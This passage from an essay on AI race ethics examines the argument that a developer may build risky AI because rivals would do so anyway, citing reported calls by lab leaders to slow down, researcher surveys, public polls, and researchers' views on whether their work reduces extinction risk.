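which means that q must be above about 39%. If the rival has only a 50% chance of going ahead in the first place, q must be about 80%. A release that proves a technology works, and shows that there is money in it, seems more likely to encourage rivals than to stop them.

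Every rival can also make the same argument. If each developer builds only because the others will, then "others will build it" is true only because they all believe it. There is some evidence that the race could be slowed. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026 and that Sam Altman agreed. Irving replied that companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said that US companies should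 pace their work even if China does not agree to.

None of this proves that a rival would hold back, and a government that distrusts another may have good reason to expect that it would not. But a developer who argues that a rival would go ahead anyway should be able to say what he has done to prevent that, such as supporting binding limits or offering to stop if others do. Otherwise he has not shown that the danger he creates is necessary.

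Employees use a version of the defence when they say someone else would take their job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told the nonprofit Palisade Research that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. He sets a higher standard than the usual defence does, which requires only that a person's work makes no difference. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.
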